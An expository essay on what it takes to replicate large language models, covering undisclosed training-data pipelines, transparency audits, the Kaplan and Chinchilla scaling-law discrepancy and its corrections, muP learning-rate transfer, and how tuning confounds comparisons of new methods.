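A developer can explain the choice of bfloat16 in one sentence. Training data takes far more explaining, because developers make a long series of decisions to turn billions of web pages into a training set. Published reports describe only some of these decisions. The rest are hard to recover, because even someone who has downloaded the model can extract only fragments of its training text.

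### From web page to training set

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this work in unusual detail. Beam is an open-weight model that has 501 billion parameters, uses 23.4 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Most reports describe the same work in a paragraph or two, so anyone trying to rebuild the model has to guess a great deal, and even Beam's report leaves some of it to guesswork.

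Reflection AI started from 245 billion web pages in HTML. It wrote its own parser, the program that extracts text from HTML, because open-source parsers often corrupt or drop mathematics and program code. Someone replicating the work with a public parser would lose some of that material without seeing an error message. They also could not start from the same pages, since only some came from Common Crawl, and Reflection AI describes the other suppliers only as third-party providers.

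Reflection AI had a model transcribe images of PDF pages, but on blank or faded pages the model sometimes repeated the same words. The team built one detector for these repetitions, another for blank pages, and a third for pages with little information, such as indexes. If a developer reported only that it added text from PDFs, the next team would run into the same problems.

Reflection AI deleted identical copies, which made up more than half of the web pages, leaving 97 billion documents. It sorted these into mathematics, code, science and technology, and everything else, and split the last group into English and other languages with a language identifier. It then removed near copies, which reduced the total for all groups except the non-English one from 111 trillion tokens to 53 trillion. If developers report only that they removed duplicates, anyone rebuilding the dataset has to guess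 how similar two pages must be to count as copies and which pages to compare. Reflection AI compared pages within each group, while Marin, a fully open project, compares all its documents together, as Held (2026) explains in *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*. Experiments give limited guidance on how thoroughly to remove duplicates. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) examines how repeated text wastes computation, but its largest model had only 344 million parameters.

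Reflection AI next filtered the pages for quality. Hand-written rules cut the English pages from 47 trillion tokens to 15 trillion, and a classifier cut those to 6.7 trillion, about a seventh of the original. Many developers apply a standard set of rules, known as the MassiveWeb filters, near the start. Reflection AI separated the technical pages first because it calculated that these rules would have deleted 80 to 88 percent of the technical web text in its final mixture, about 1.8 trillion tokens. It trained the classifier, which it describes as small and in-house, on several hundred thousand pages that a language model had labelled as worth keeping or not. It describes the language model as a strong model with a handwritten prompt. These descriptions are enough to build a similar filter but not to reproduce the same one.

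The developer must also decide how much of each kind of text to use. Beam's mixture was 35.5 percent code, 35 percent English web pages, 24 percent science and technology, and 5 percent web pages in other languages. Training went through the code 2.3 times on average but used only part of the non-English text. Reflection AI also ranked the English pages in twenty tiers of quality, kept the top nine, and repeated the best pages about twice. Marin sorts its text into 200 groups by topic and quality and sets a separate sampling rate for each, so a table with four or five rows may summarize hundreds of numbers.

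A table for the whole run also leaves out the order in which the model saw the text. Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, reports that Marin's developers changed the mixture during the pretraining of their largest model and lengthened its input twice. Researchers disagree about the best order. Many developers save examples of reasoning for a late stage, but Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, recommends including them early. He had trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, and none could reliably combine two facts from a few short sentences. He inferred his advice from that failure and did not test early inclusion against late.

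Finally, some of the text may be synthetic. Nvidia's public dataset Nemotron-CC, for example, includes web pages that a language model has rewritten. To repeat this, a rebuilder needs to know which model rewrote the pages, what instructions it was given, and how many versions it made of each page. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), a small model produced up to 16 paraphrases of each document in styles that included questions, lists of frequently asked questions, and tables. The paper's figure for training computation excludes the paraphrasing. That is reasonable for the paper's purpose, but someone budgeting from such a figure would underestimate the total computation needed.

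### What developers disclose

The GPT-3 paper gave the sources of the model's training text, the share of each, and the formula for its web filter. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, discloses only that the pretraining text included publicly available data and data licensed from others, which is not enough to rebuild the dataset. OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons for withholding the model's size, hardware, training computation, dataset construction and training method.

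The Foundation Model Transparency Index, published by Stanford researchers, scores developers on how much they disclose. Disclosure improved in the 2024 edition and declined again in the 2025 edition. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) applied 24 of the index's pretraining indicators to 41 model releases from 17 families. Each release scored one point for every indicator its documents met. The 27 open-weight releases averaged 5.19 points and the 14 fully open ones averaged 16.07. No open-weight release scored above 10, and the lowest score among the fully open ones was 14.

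| Information disclosed | Open-weight entries (of 27) | Fully open entries (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the training data | 23 | 14 |
| Purpose of each processing step | 14 | 14 |
| How the developer carried out each step | 6 | 14 |
| How the developer acquired the data | 5 | 14 |
| Largest public sources | 1 | 8 |
| Shares of each language | 2 | 0 |
| Shares of each domain | 0 | 3 |
| Enough detail to obtain the data again | 0 | 14 |
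| Training code | 0 | 14 |

Developers of open-weight models were more than twice as likely to explain why they processed the data as how they did it. Of the 41 entries, 37 gave the size of the dataset, which is the least useful figure for someone trying to rebuild it.

Later releases were often less informative than earlier ones. In 24 comparisons between successive releases in a model family, the score fell 11 times and rose six times. Meta's first Llama report lists seven sources and their shares, beginning with Common Crawl at 67 percent. For Llama 2, Meta described the data as a new mix of publicly available sources. For Llama 3.1, it gave four broad categories, with general knowledge making up half of the text, but it explained its processing better than it had for Llama 2.

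These scores measure documentation, and nobody tried to rebuild a model from it. Part of the gap between the groups follows from their definitions, because Islam and Zaman classed a release as fully open if its code and data were available, and some indicators then gave credit for that availability. A language model did the first round of scoring. Both researchers checked every decision, but the second could see what the first had recorded. The requirements are also strict. The Llama 3.1 report gives the computation used for pretraining but earned no point for it because Meta did not explain how it had arrived at the number. Some points, such as those for describing payments to licensors, would not help anyone rebuild a model. The audit covers only models that outsiders can download, so it excludes GPT-4 and its successors, which would presumably lower the average.

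### Rebuilding the dataset behind CLIP

Researchers can find out what an undisclosed dataset is worth by keeping the model and training settings fixed and changing only the data. *Demystifying CLIP Data* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2023) did this with CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021 that learned from captioned images to match pictures with text. Xu and colleagues, most of them at Meta, believed that CLIP owed its success mainly to its data and not to its architecture or training objective, the parts OpenAI had described in detail.

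OpenAI had explained the data in a few sentences. It collected 400 million pairs of images and text from "a variety of publicly available sources," looked for text containing any of 500,000 search terms, and kept up to 20,000 pairs for each term. The terms included every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia, pairs of words that often occur together, and the titles of popular Wikipedia articles. OpenAI did not give the cut-offs for the word pairs or the titles. Xu and colleagues set the word-pair cut-off to get about 100,000 pairs and filled the rest of the list with titles. They could not find the search volumes OpenAI had used to rank the titles, so they substituted page views from 26 randomly chosen days.

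They trained the same small version of CLIP on several datasets, showing it 12.8 billion image-text pairs each time. The table gives each trained model's accuracy on ImageNet, a test of naming the object in a photograph, with no training on ImageNet itself.

| Training data | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web pairs | 54.1% |
| English web pairs | 57.4% |
| Pairs matching a search term, no limit per term | 60.8% |
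| Pairs matching a search term, at most 20,000 per term | 65.5% |
| OpenAI's own dataset | 63.4% |
| LAION-400M, an earlier public substitute | 60.0% |

The rebuilt dataset was better than OpenAI's, and it stayed ahead with two larger versions of the model, though by only 0.7 points on the largest. Repeated runs of the small version differed by about 0.1 points, so chance does not explain the result. The limit per term produced much of the gain. When Xu and colleagues removed it and trained on all 1.6 billion matching pairs, four times as many, accuracy fell to 61.9 percent because a few common words such as "photo" dominated the set.

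The exact limit hardly mattered, since using 15,000 or 35,000 pairs per term instead of 20,000 changed accuracy on ImageNet by at most 0.1 points. The guessed cut-offs evidently did little harm either. In this case, someone rebuilding the dataset needed the idea of a limit far more than its exact value, and OpenAI had published that idea in half a sentence.

The raw material mattered more. Xu and colleagues used the same method to select a billion pairs from DataComp, a public collection of 12.8 billion. A model trained on these averaged 57.5 percent over 26 tasks, compared with 60.3 percent for a model trained on a billion pairs that the team had extracted from Common Crawl with its own parser. DataComp's pairs also came from Common Crawl, and Xu and colleagues suspect that its parser caused the gap. It kept only image addresses beginning with "http," which excluded the shorter addresses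 that many well-made websites use. Nobody has confirmed this explanation by running the parser with and without that rule. If it is right, much of the difference comes from a line of code that most papers would not mention.

Meta replicated the procedure behind OpenAI's CLIP dataset but never learned what the dataset contained. The replication came more than two years after CLIP's release. Other groups could use the released CLIP model to choose image-text pairs, which gave them less reason to work out the original method, so the delay does not show that the problem was hard.

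### Changing only the text

Researchers have run the same kind of experiment on language models. FineWeb is a public dataset of 15 trillion tokens that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, extracted from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl. To choose its filters, Hugging Face trained models that differed only in their data. Each had 1.82 billion parameters, and most were trained on about 28 billion tokens. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo and colleagues, 2024) reports that FineWeb-Edu, a subset chosen for educational value, gave much better results on tests of knowledge and reasoning. DataComp-LM, or DCLM, launched in the same year as a competition to select the best training data for standard models of up to 7 billion parameters. Its organisers found that filtering with a classifier was the key step. Their own 7-billion-parameter model scored 64 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice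 test of academic subjects. This was 6.6 points better than the previous best model with open data, with 40 percent less computation.

Both datasets have since become baselines. Allen-Zhu cites Nvidia's comparison of models with 8 billion parameters, each trained on a trillion tokens. The model trained on Nemotron-CC, which includes rewritten pages, scored 3 points higher than one trained on DCLM's data and 7 points higher than one trained on FineWeb-Edu, averaged over ten benchmarks. Allen-Zhu himself studied a change to the architecture that he calls Canon layers, which mix information between neighbouring tokens using little compute. At the same model size and number of tokens, Canon layers added 0.8 points on a similar set of benchmarks.

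This is good evidence that the choice of dataset can matter more than a new architecture, but it does not show that undisclosed details matter more than headline methods. Nvidia presented Nemotron-CC as a contribution in its own right, and the idea of rewriting web pages can be described in one sentence. Work that is the headline method in a paper about data can also appear as an engineering detail in a report about a model.

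More recent studies have tested individual steps of data preparation. *CuraWeb* (2026) reports the effect of replacing one part of its pipeline at a time. Filtering with a model as well as with rules left performance about the same but doubled the amount of good text that survived. Sampling all the text equally, instead of favouring the better documents, made the trained model noticeably worse. Selection also matters in post-training. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes a fully open model, reports that training on 1.1 million strictly chosen sample conversations gave a slightly higher average score than training on 1.8 million chosen more loosely (68.8 against 68.0), although some of the six test scores got worse.

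Results like these do not carry over reliably to larger models. Reflection AI sorted its English web text into twenty quality tiers and tested how many to keep. Keeping the top three worked best for its smallest models, while the largest it tested did best with the top six. The model it planned to train was larger still, so the team extrapolated by judgement and kept the top nine. Someone trying to reproduce the model who copied the best setting from a published small-scale experiment would probably have thrown away too much text.

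The team also had to correct for repetition. A small model trained on few tokens may never repeat a page, while the full-sized model trains on the best pages several times, so small experiments make a small, high-quality dataset look better than it is. Reflection AI therefore shrank the available data in proportion to the amount of training each model received. Someone who knew the final mixture but not this precaution could copy Beam, but would make mistakes when choosing data for the next model.

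### What a better classifier is worth

Benchmark points are a poor measure of value because a point may be cheap on one test and expensive on another. Developers often convert an improvement into a compute multiplier, which is how many times more computation they would have needed to reach the same performance without it. Reflection AI trained baseline models of increasing size and fitted a curve to their losses,

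L(C) = aCᵇ + c,

where C is the computation used, b is negative, and c is the loss that would remain however much computation one spent. If a model trained on better data reaches loss L with computation C, the multiplier is

(1/C) × ((L − c)/a)^(1/b).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that c is 1.700 and b is −0.15, and that the baseline reaches a loss of 2.500. A better classifier lowers the loss to 2.465 with the same computation, so the part that training can remove falls from 0.800 to 0.765. To reach 2.465 with the old data, the developer would need (0.800/0.765)^(1/0.15), or about 1.35 times as much computation. A 1.4 percent reduction in the loss is therefore worth 35 percent more computation. This multiplier depends heavily on the fitted curve. If c were 1.900, with b unchanged, it would be 1.49.

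Reflection AI measured a multiplier of 1.35 for its own classifier over the public one from DCLM. Both classifiers sorted the same English web text, and the models followed the same schedule for repeating the better tiers. Favouring the better pages within the text it kept gave a further gain of roughly 10 percent over sampling all the kept pages equally. The company treats changes of less than 5 percent as noise.

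These multipliers amount to a modest saving in training time. Beam's pretraining took just under four weeks on 6,144 chips. Even if the whole gain had carried over, a rival with the same machines and DCLM's classifier would have needed only about ten more days to match it. The gain would be smaller than that, because Reflection AI measured it on general web text, and English web pages made up only 35 percent of the mixture. It also compared against a classifier from 2024, and newer public datasets would have been harder to beat.

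But Beam's report describes dozens of such choices, and small gains multiply. Five improvements of 10 percent each would combine to a factor of 1.6. A rival also cannot always make up for worse data with more computation, because a longer run needs more text. Reflection AI already had to repeat its 13.7 trillion distinct tokens 1.7 times on average.

Data looks less dominant when measured this way than it did in benchmark points. Allen-Zhu's Canon layers let a model with 8 billion parameters reach the same MMLU score with about 30 percent fewer tokens, a multiplier of roughly 1.4. The multiplier for Reflection AI's classifier is about the same, though MMLU scores and loss on web text are not strictly comparable.

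### How much of the gap public datasets have closed

Buck and Anders, in *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, note that open-weight developers keep their data mixtures secret and add, "I don't think this is very important." But they were considering what outsiders need to know to make AI safe, and a mixture could be unimportant for that purpose and still improve a model. They also write that open-weight models are not far behind closed ones despite "less compute and worse data," which implies that worse data holds a model back. In a footnote, they acknowledge that distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, probably makes the open-weight models look closer than they are.

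Fully open models provide a better test because their developers can use only text they can share. Marin's latest large run drew on 152 open datasets containing 25 trillion tokens, which is more than Beam's whole training run used but less than the 111 trillion tokens Reflection AI started with. To set the proportions, the team trained just over 1,000 small models on different mixtures and fitted a formula that predicts benchmark scores from the sampling rates. Held reports that the list of sources, the processing code and the results of the small runs are all public, so a newcomer can start from them instead of guessing.

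A mixture can also serve more than one model. For Marin 32B, the team deliberately reused the mixture from its 8-billion-parameter model, which centred on Nemotron-CC. This mostly worked, according to Marin's retrospective on the run. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, described the early weeks of the project's largest run as going "almost boringly well" and in line with predictions. The run finished pretraining on 5 November 2026 after 18 trillion tokens. The model uses about 23 billion parameters per token, nearly the same as Beam, so comparing the two would be interesting, although they also differ in architecture.

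Even with public data, fully open models still trail the best open-weight ones. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) puts Marin's Snowball, a fully open model released in October 2026, nine to fifteen months behind open-weight models of similar size. The lag has several possible causes besides data, including the amount of computation. Feuer cites immature software and a shortage of good public data for reinforcement learning, and adds that other new laboratories buy closed datasets from brokers. The gap in web text has narrowed a good deal, but much of the data for post-training remains private.

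The public supply also depends on a handful of laboratories, which provide most of the volume in Marin's 152 datasets. Nvidia, whose Nemotron-CC was the core of Marin's earlier mixtures, releases "a good amount, but not all" of the data behind its Nemotron models (Lambert, 2026, *Open Language Models*). If these laboratories stopped publishing, existing datasets would remain available, but developers without their own crawls and filters would have to work out later improvements themselves.

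## Hyperparameters: how they are found and carried to larger models

A model's published hyperparameters suit only that model. Anyone who changes the size, architecture or data needs new values, which is why EleutherAI had to guess a learning rate between two of OpenAI's for GPT-NeoX-20B. Hyperparameters fit in one table and ought to be much easier to pass on than training data, but a method for finding good settings is more useful than a list of them.

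### What the main settings do

The learning rate usually changes during a run. It rises from near zero to its peak during warm-up, because the first gradients are erratic, and decays later so that the parameters can settle.

| Setting | What it controls | Too low or too short | Too high or too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Size of each update | The model learns slowly | The loss jumps or diverges |
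| Warm-up | Time the learning rate takes to reach its peak | Early updates can upset the run | Much of the run passes at a low rate |
| Decay period | Time over which the learning rate falls | Learning stalls early | The run ends while updates are still large |
| Batch size | Text behind each update | Updates are noisy | The same text yields too few updates |
| Weight decay | Pull of the parameters towards zero | Parameters can keep growing | The pull undoes what the model learns |
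| Initialisation | Spread of the random starting values | Signals fade from layer to layer | Signals grow from layer to layer |

The right value of one setting depends on the others. For example, a developer who changes the batch size usually has to change the learning rate too. The period over which the learning rate decays also has to match the length of the run. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) found that models became noticeably worse when the decay period was more than 25 percent longer than the training. BLOOM's decay period was about 12 percent longer than its training, so stopping before the decay finished probably did the model little harm.

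The best values also change with size. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, an OpenAI study from four months before GPT-3, found that larger models needed lower learning rates. For most of their runs they used a rule of thumb,

learning rate ≈ 0.003239 − 0.0001395 × ln N,

where N is the number of parameters. They warned that it fails above 10 billion parameters. Above about 12 billion it gives a negative learning rate, so OpenAI must have chosen GPT-3's in some other way.

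Developers cannot search for these values at full size. Trying every combination of five values for each of the six settings in the table would take 15,625 runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues note that developers can typically train a very large model only once. Developers therefore tune small models and extrapolate. They either fit a formula to the best values at several small sizes or rescale the network so that the best value stays the same as the network grows.

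### Two rules for dividing up the computation

The most expensive choice is how large to make the model and how much text to train it on. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the total is

C ≈ 6ND,

where D is the number of tokens. With a fixed C, doubling the model's size halves the text it can read.

Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the amount of text as C^0.27, where C is the computation used for training. By this rule, a developer with ten times the computation should make the model 5.4 times larger but train it on only 1.9 times as much text. The rule influenced the size of GPT-3, and other developers followed the same approach. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters, and Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion, but both were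 trained on about as much text as GPT-3, roughly 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and reached a different rule. They estimated it in three ways. They took the lowest loss that any model had reached at each amount of computation, they compared models of different sizes at nine fixed budgets, and they fitted a formula to the final losses:

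L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss left with unlimited parameters and text. The other terms are the penalties for having too few parameters and too little text. Substituting D = C/(6N) and minimizing the loss gives a best model size that grows as C^a, where a = β/(α + β). The three methods gave values for a of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, so parameters and text should grow about equally. The usual summary is 20 tokens per parameter, compared with fewer than two for GPT-3.

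To test the rule, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as Gopher, but with only 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, compared with 60.0 for Gopher. The new rule may not explain the whole gain, because Chinchilla also used a better optimizer and stored its parameters at higher precision, and these two changes together clearly helped a model with 680 million parameters. In a cleaner comparison, the team trained two models with 10²¹ operations each. The one with 2.8 billion parameters, the size DeepMind's rule recommended, did better than the one with 4.7 billion, the size Kaplan's rule recommended.

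### Why the rules differed

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning rate schedule caused the discrepancy. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same long decay period for every model, so at any earlier point in the run the rate was still high and the model performed worse than it could have. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation by reproducing Kaplan's result and then correcting one thing at a time. They analysed more than 900 training runs on two datasets. The table gives the exponent a after each correction.

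| Set-up | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Count the last layer's computation | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Match the decay to the length of training | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Tune the optimizer for each size, with no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The first row is fairly close to the 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues found before adjusting for batch size. Their count of compute left out the last layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into token probabilities. That layer does most of the computation in a tiny model but little of it in a large one, so small models seemed to need less compute than they did. Their warm-up lasted 3,000 steps, or 1.57 billion tokens, which was longer than some of the small models should have trained in total. Their batch size of about half a million tokens left the small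 models only a few hundred updates. The decay period, which Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed, made little difference.

The final tuning also involved β₂, which controls how long the size of past gradients affects the optimizer's updates. Porian and colleagues first left it at the usual 0.95, but small batches gave poor results until they raised it. Someone who tested small batches without changing β₂ would have concluded that small batches don't work.

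In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) independently attributed much of the gap to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters, combined with the small size of Kaplan's models. Pearce and Song did not identify the warm-up problem. Porian and colleagues worked at about Kaplan's scale, well below Hoffmann's, and note that all these distortions shrink as models grow.

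Kaplan and colleagues published the length of the warm-up, the batch size and the way they counted parameters, and warned that they might have left an important setting untuned. Readers had these details for four years before anyone showed which ones mattered. This resembles what Collins calls mismatched salience, except that here the experts didn't know which details mattered either.

### Errors in the Chinchilla fit

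Hoffmann's study also contained a mistake. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to replicate its fitted formula. They did not have the original data, so they worked out the size, computation and loss of 240 models from the position and colour of the dots in a published chart's graphics file. The published formula fitted these points badly.

The fit published by Hoffmann and colleagues had two faults. The text rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone raises the predicted penalty for too little text by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. The exact value appeared only in comments in the paper's source file. Their fitting program also averaged the errors over the models instead of summing them. This made the numbers so small that the program stopped before reaching the best fit, as one of Hoffmann's co-authors later confirmed.

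The same fault made the results look far too certain. The published range for a was 0.454 to 0.455, and Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would have taken about 600,000 training runs. Their own fit was

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

At Chinchilla's scale this formula gives about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with Hoffmann's other two methods, while the faulty one gives about 70. DeepMind had trained Chinchilla at 20, so the error did not affect that model. The rule is still uncertain for much larger models. At 10²⁶ operations, anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter fits the data.

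### What the wrong rule cost

The corrected formula can also estimate the waste. For each row below, it gives the loss the model should reach and the least computation needed to reach it.

| Training plan | Parameters | Tokens | Computation used, relative to the least needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's rule at 10²¹ operations | 4.7 billion | 36 billion | 1.1 |
| Kaplan's rule at Gopher's budget | 485 billion | 198 billion | 3.4 |
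| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.6 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 2.0 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 2.9 |

Following Kaplan's rule wastes little compute in a small experiment but a great deal in a leading model. The table applies the rule as Hoffmann and colleagues did. If one assumes very small batches instead, the rule recommends 800 billion parameters at Gopher's compute budget, and the factor is 6.6. DeepMind made Gopher smaller than that, which limited the waste.

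Under the Chinchilla rule with corrected constants, a model with about 41 billion parameters trained on 780 billion tokens could match GPT-3 and reduce training computation by a factor of 1.6. Ben Cottier had estimated a factor of about 3, with 15 billion parameters and 1.17 trillion tokens, because he used the faulty constants in Hoffmann's published formula. The corrected saving is still larger than the factor of 1.35 that Reflection AI measured for its data classifier, and the smaller model also takes much less computation to run. The rule came too late for the GPT-3 replications. Meta had finished training OPT two months before Hoffmann's paper appeared, and BigScience started training BLOOM the month it appeared.

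Hoffmann and colleagues presented the Chinchilla rule as their contribution, and anyone can state it in a sentence. But Kaplan and colleagues missed it because of engineering details, such as a warm-up that was too long for small models. Finding it would have taken little computation. Porian and colleagues' tuning runs and one of their scaling experiments together took about 3.6 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 needed. Yet 26 months passed between Kaplan's paper and Hoffmann's, probably because few people thought a published rule needed checking. If DeepMind had kept the rule to itself, its rivals could have gone on wasting computation for some time, even with every setting in OpenAI's table.

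### Keeping the best learning rate the same

Another method, maximal update parametrization (μP), avoids the need to predict how the best learning rate changes with model size. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) describes how to use it to rescale a network so that the best rate for a narrow model is also close to the best for a wide one.

Each unit in a hidden layer adds up n products of a weight and an input, where n is the layer's width. At the start the weights are random, and positive and negative products partly cancel, so the sum grows only as √n. Developers normally scale the starting weights by 1/√n to match. Training changes the weights in directions that line up with the inputs, so the changes do not cancel, and their effect grows as n. With Adam, the most common type of optimizer, the size of each change depends mainly on the learning rate, so a rate that suits a narrow layer is too high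 for a wide one.

Lowering the rate for the whole network does not solve this, because the embedding layer does not have the same problem and would then learn too slowly. μP gives each type of layer its own rule, where η is the rate found on the small model:

| Weights | Variance of starting values | Learning rate with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Input (embeddings) | does not change with n | η |
| Hidden | proportional to 1/n | η × (small width / n) |
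| Output | proportional to 1/n² | η × (small width / n) |

It also divides attention scores by d instead of √d, where d is the size of the vectors being compared. For a model 16 times wider than the small one, the developer divides the learning rate of the hidden and output weights by 16 and keeps the embedding learning rate the same.

In *Tensor Programs V*'s translation and language experiments, copying settings from a small model to a large one without these rules made training diverge. Using the rules, the team tuned a 40-million-parameter model and applied its settings to a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. The search used 7 percent as much compute as training the large model. The resulting model beat OpenAI's published model of the same size on most tests and came close to the 13-billion-parameter one.

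As a check, the team retrained the 6.7-billion-parameter model with OpenAI's original settings, but mistakenly gave it a different form of attention from the μP model's. The μP model also kept diverging in 16-bit arithmetic, so they trained it in 32-bit, and they lacked the resources to retrain the comparison model the same way. The final losses, 1.98 and 2.03, therefore differ for at least three possible reasons: the hyperparameters, the form of attention and the numerical precision.

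μP has other limits. Its theory covers width, and evidence for carrying settings over to deeper models, larger batches or longer runs was only experimental. The best initialisation did not carry over well to deeper models. Weight decay is not among the settings that the method can transfer, yet it may do much of the work. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, found that μP's assumptions hold only briefly at the start of language model training. After that, weight decay keeps the updates in proportion across widths, and μP acts mostly as an extra warm-up. They could largely replace it by changing the warm-up schedule. Depth remains disputed too, according to *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026).

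### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, compared μP with simply fitting a formula. They trained models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters at up to seven learning rates, for about 120 billion tokens each, and extrapolated the losses to 500 billion tokens. The best rate was proportional to

N^−0.22 × D^−0.35.

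Doubling the number of parameters lowers the best learning rate by about 14 percent, and doubling the amount of training text lowers it by about 22 percent. Kaplan's rule of thumb had no term for the amount of text.

They then trained a model with 4 billion parameters using each method. The model trained with the fitted formula scored 43.5 percent on MMLU, compared with 42.2 percent for the one trained with μP, and the formula also did better at 12 billion parameters. Zhou and colleagues think that newer architectures have removed much of the need for μP. Their models use QK-norm, which rescales the vectors that attention compares, and did not show the instability that μP was designed to prevent. The instability appeared when they left QK-norm out of the calculation. They tested only mixture-of-experts models, which use a fraction of their parameters for each token, and μP might do better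 in other designs. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) lists several recent extensions of μP to other architectures and optimizers.

Many developers have also stopped setting the length of a training run in advance. They use a schedule called warmup-stable-decay, which keeps the learning rate constant for most of the run and lowers it only when they decide to finish. A team in BigScience's position could now stop early and still complete the decay.

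The Chinchilla rule has held up fairly well. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested how much the result depends on details of the analysis and confirmed it. Researchers are still improving the formula, and in one comparison in *Skaling* (2026), a new version cut the error of the farthest predictions to about a sixth. But many developers now choose to depart from the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this ratio minimises the loss for a given training budget but ignores the cost of running the model. A small model trained for longer is cheaper to use. Beam was trained on about 1,000 tokens for each parameter it uses at a time, although the rule was not designed for models of its type.

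A newcomer can therefore find the main methods in public papers, along with complete settings for fully open models, though not for closed ones such as GPT-4. Public formulas also transfer less well to other setups than they appear to. Porian and colleagues compared their formula for the learning rate with one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the two differed by a factor of two to three, possibly because of different weight decay. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that many omit details needed to replicate their conclusions.

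Cottier's 2022 estimates suggest that knowing the hyperparameters saves a modest amount of work. He put the saving from a full list at 8 percent of the computation needed to replicate a model like GPT-3, with a range of 1 to 20 percent, and guessed that OpenAI's list had saved EleutherAI about two weeks. He did not measure either figure. A developer without a list can run a search like Zhou's, but trying all seven rates at all four sizes would take 28 runs and about 3.4 trillion tokens. That is nearly seven times as much text as the final model was trained on, though the runs would use smaller models.

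## How much of a gain comes from a new method and how much from tuning

Details such as hyperparameters could account for much of a model's quality, even if a list of them saves other developers little work. The first part of the claim about secrecy is that these details account for more of the quality than headline methods do. Papers that introduce new methods are weak evidence for or against this, because their comparisons often mix the effect of the method with the effect of tuning.

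### Why a new method looks better than it is

A researcher who invents a training method may spend months adjusting its settings. She then compares it with an older method, for which she has copied the settings from an earlier paper. Suppose these are the final losses, in an invented example:

| | Copied settings | Tuned settings |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 3.30 | 3.25 |
| New method | 3.31 | 3.24 |

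Her paper compares 3.24 with 3.30 and reports an improvement of 0.06. With both methods tuned, the improvement is only 0.01. A sceptic who tried the new method with the copied settings would get 3.31 and wrongly conclude that the method was useless.

Even with all four numbers, there is no single answer to how much of the 0.06 comes from the method. If she tunes first, tuning lowers the loss by 0.05 and the new method lowers it by another 0.01. If she changes the method first, the loss rises by 0.01, and tuning then lowers it by 0.07. The order matters because the two methods need different settings.

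To compare methods fairly, researchers need to give each one the same amount of tuning. They also need to test several model sizes, because an advantage can shrink or grow as models get larger, and to finish each training run, because the method that is ahead early may not stay ahead. They need to repeat runs with different seeds, the numbers used to generate a model's random starting values, because runs that differ only in their seeds end with slightly different losses. Even then, the older method has an advantage, since other researchers have spent years learning which of its settings matter.

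### Old methods with better settings

Several teams have gone back to an old method and trained it properly. In *RoBERTa* (2019), Liu, Ott and colleagues retrained BERT, a language model that Google had released the year before. They kept its architecture but trained it for longer, in larger batches and on about ten times as much text, and dropped one of its two training tasks. Their version matched or beat the models that other groups had since presented as improvements on BERT. Much of this gain came from the extra text and computation.

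In *Revisiting ResNets* (2021), Bello, Fedus and colleagues updated ResNet, an image classifier from 2015. Better training methods raised its accuracy on ImageNet from 79.0 to 82.2 percent, and two small changes to the architecture added another 1.2 points.

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested many published changes to the Transformer, the architecture behind GPT-3 and nearly all later language models. They programmed the changes in one code base and found that most made no meaningful difference. Those that did help were mostly either minor or had been developed in the same code base. The team suspected that the gains depended on implementation details. If so, a reader could program a method exactly as its paper describes and still not get the benefit. But the team mostly did not tune each change separately,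 so some useful methods may have looked useless.

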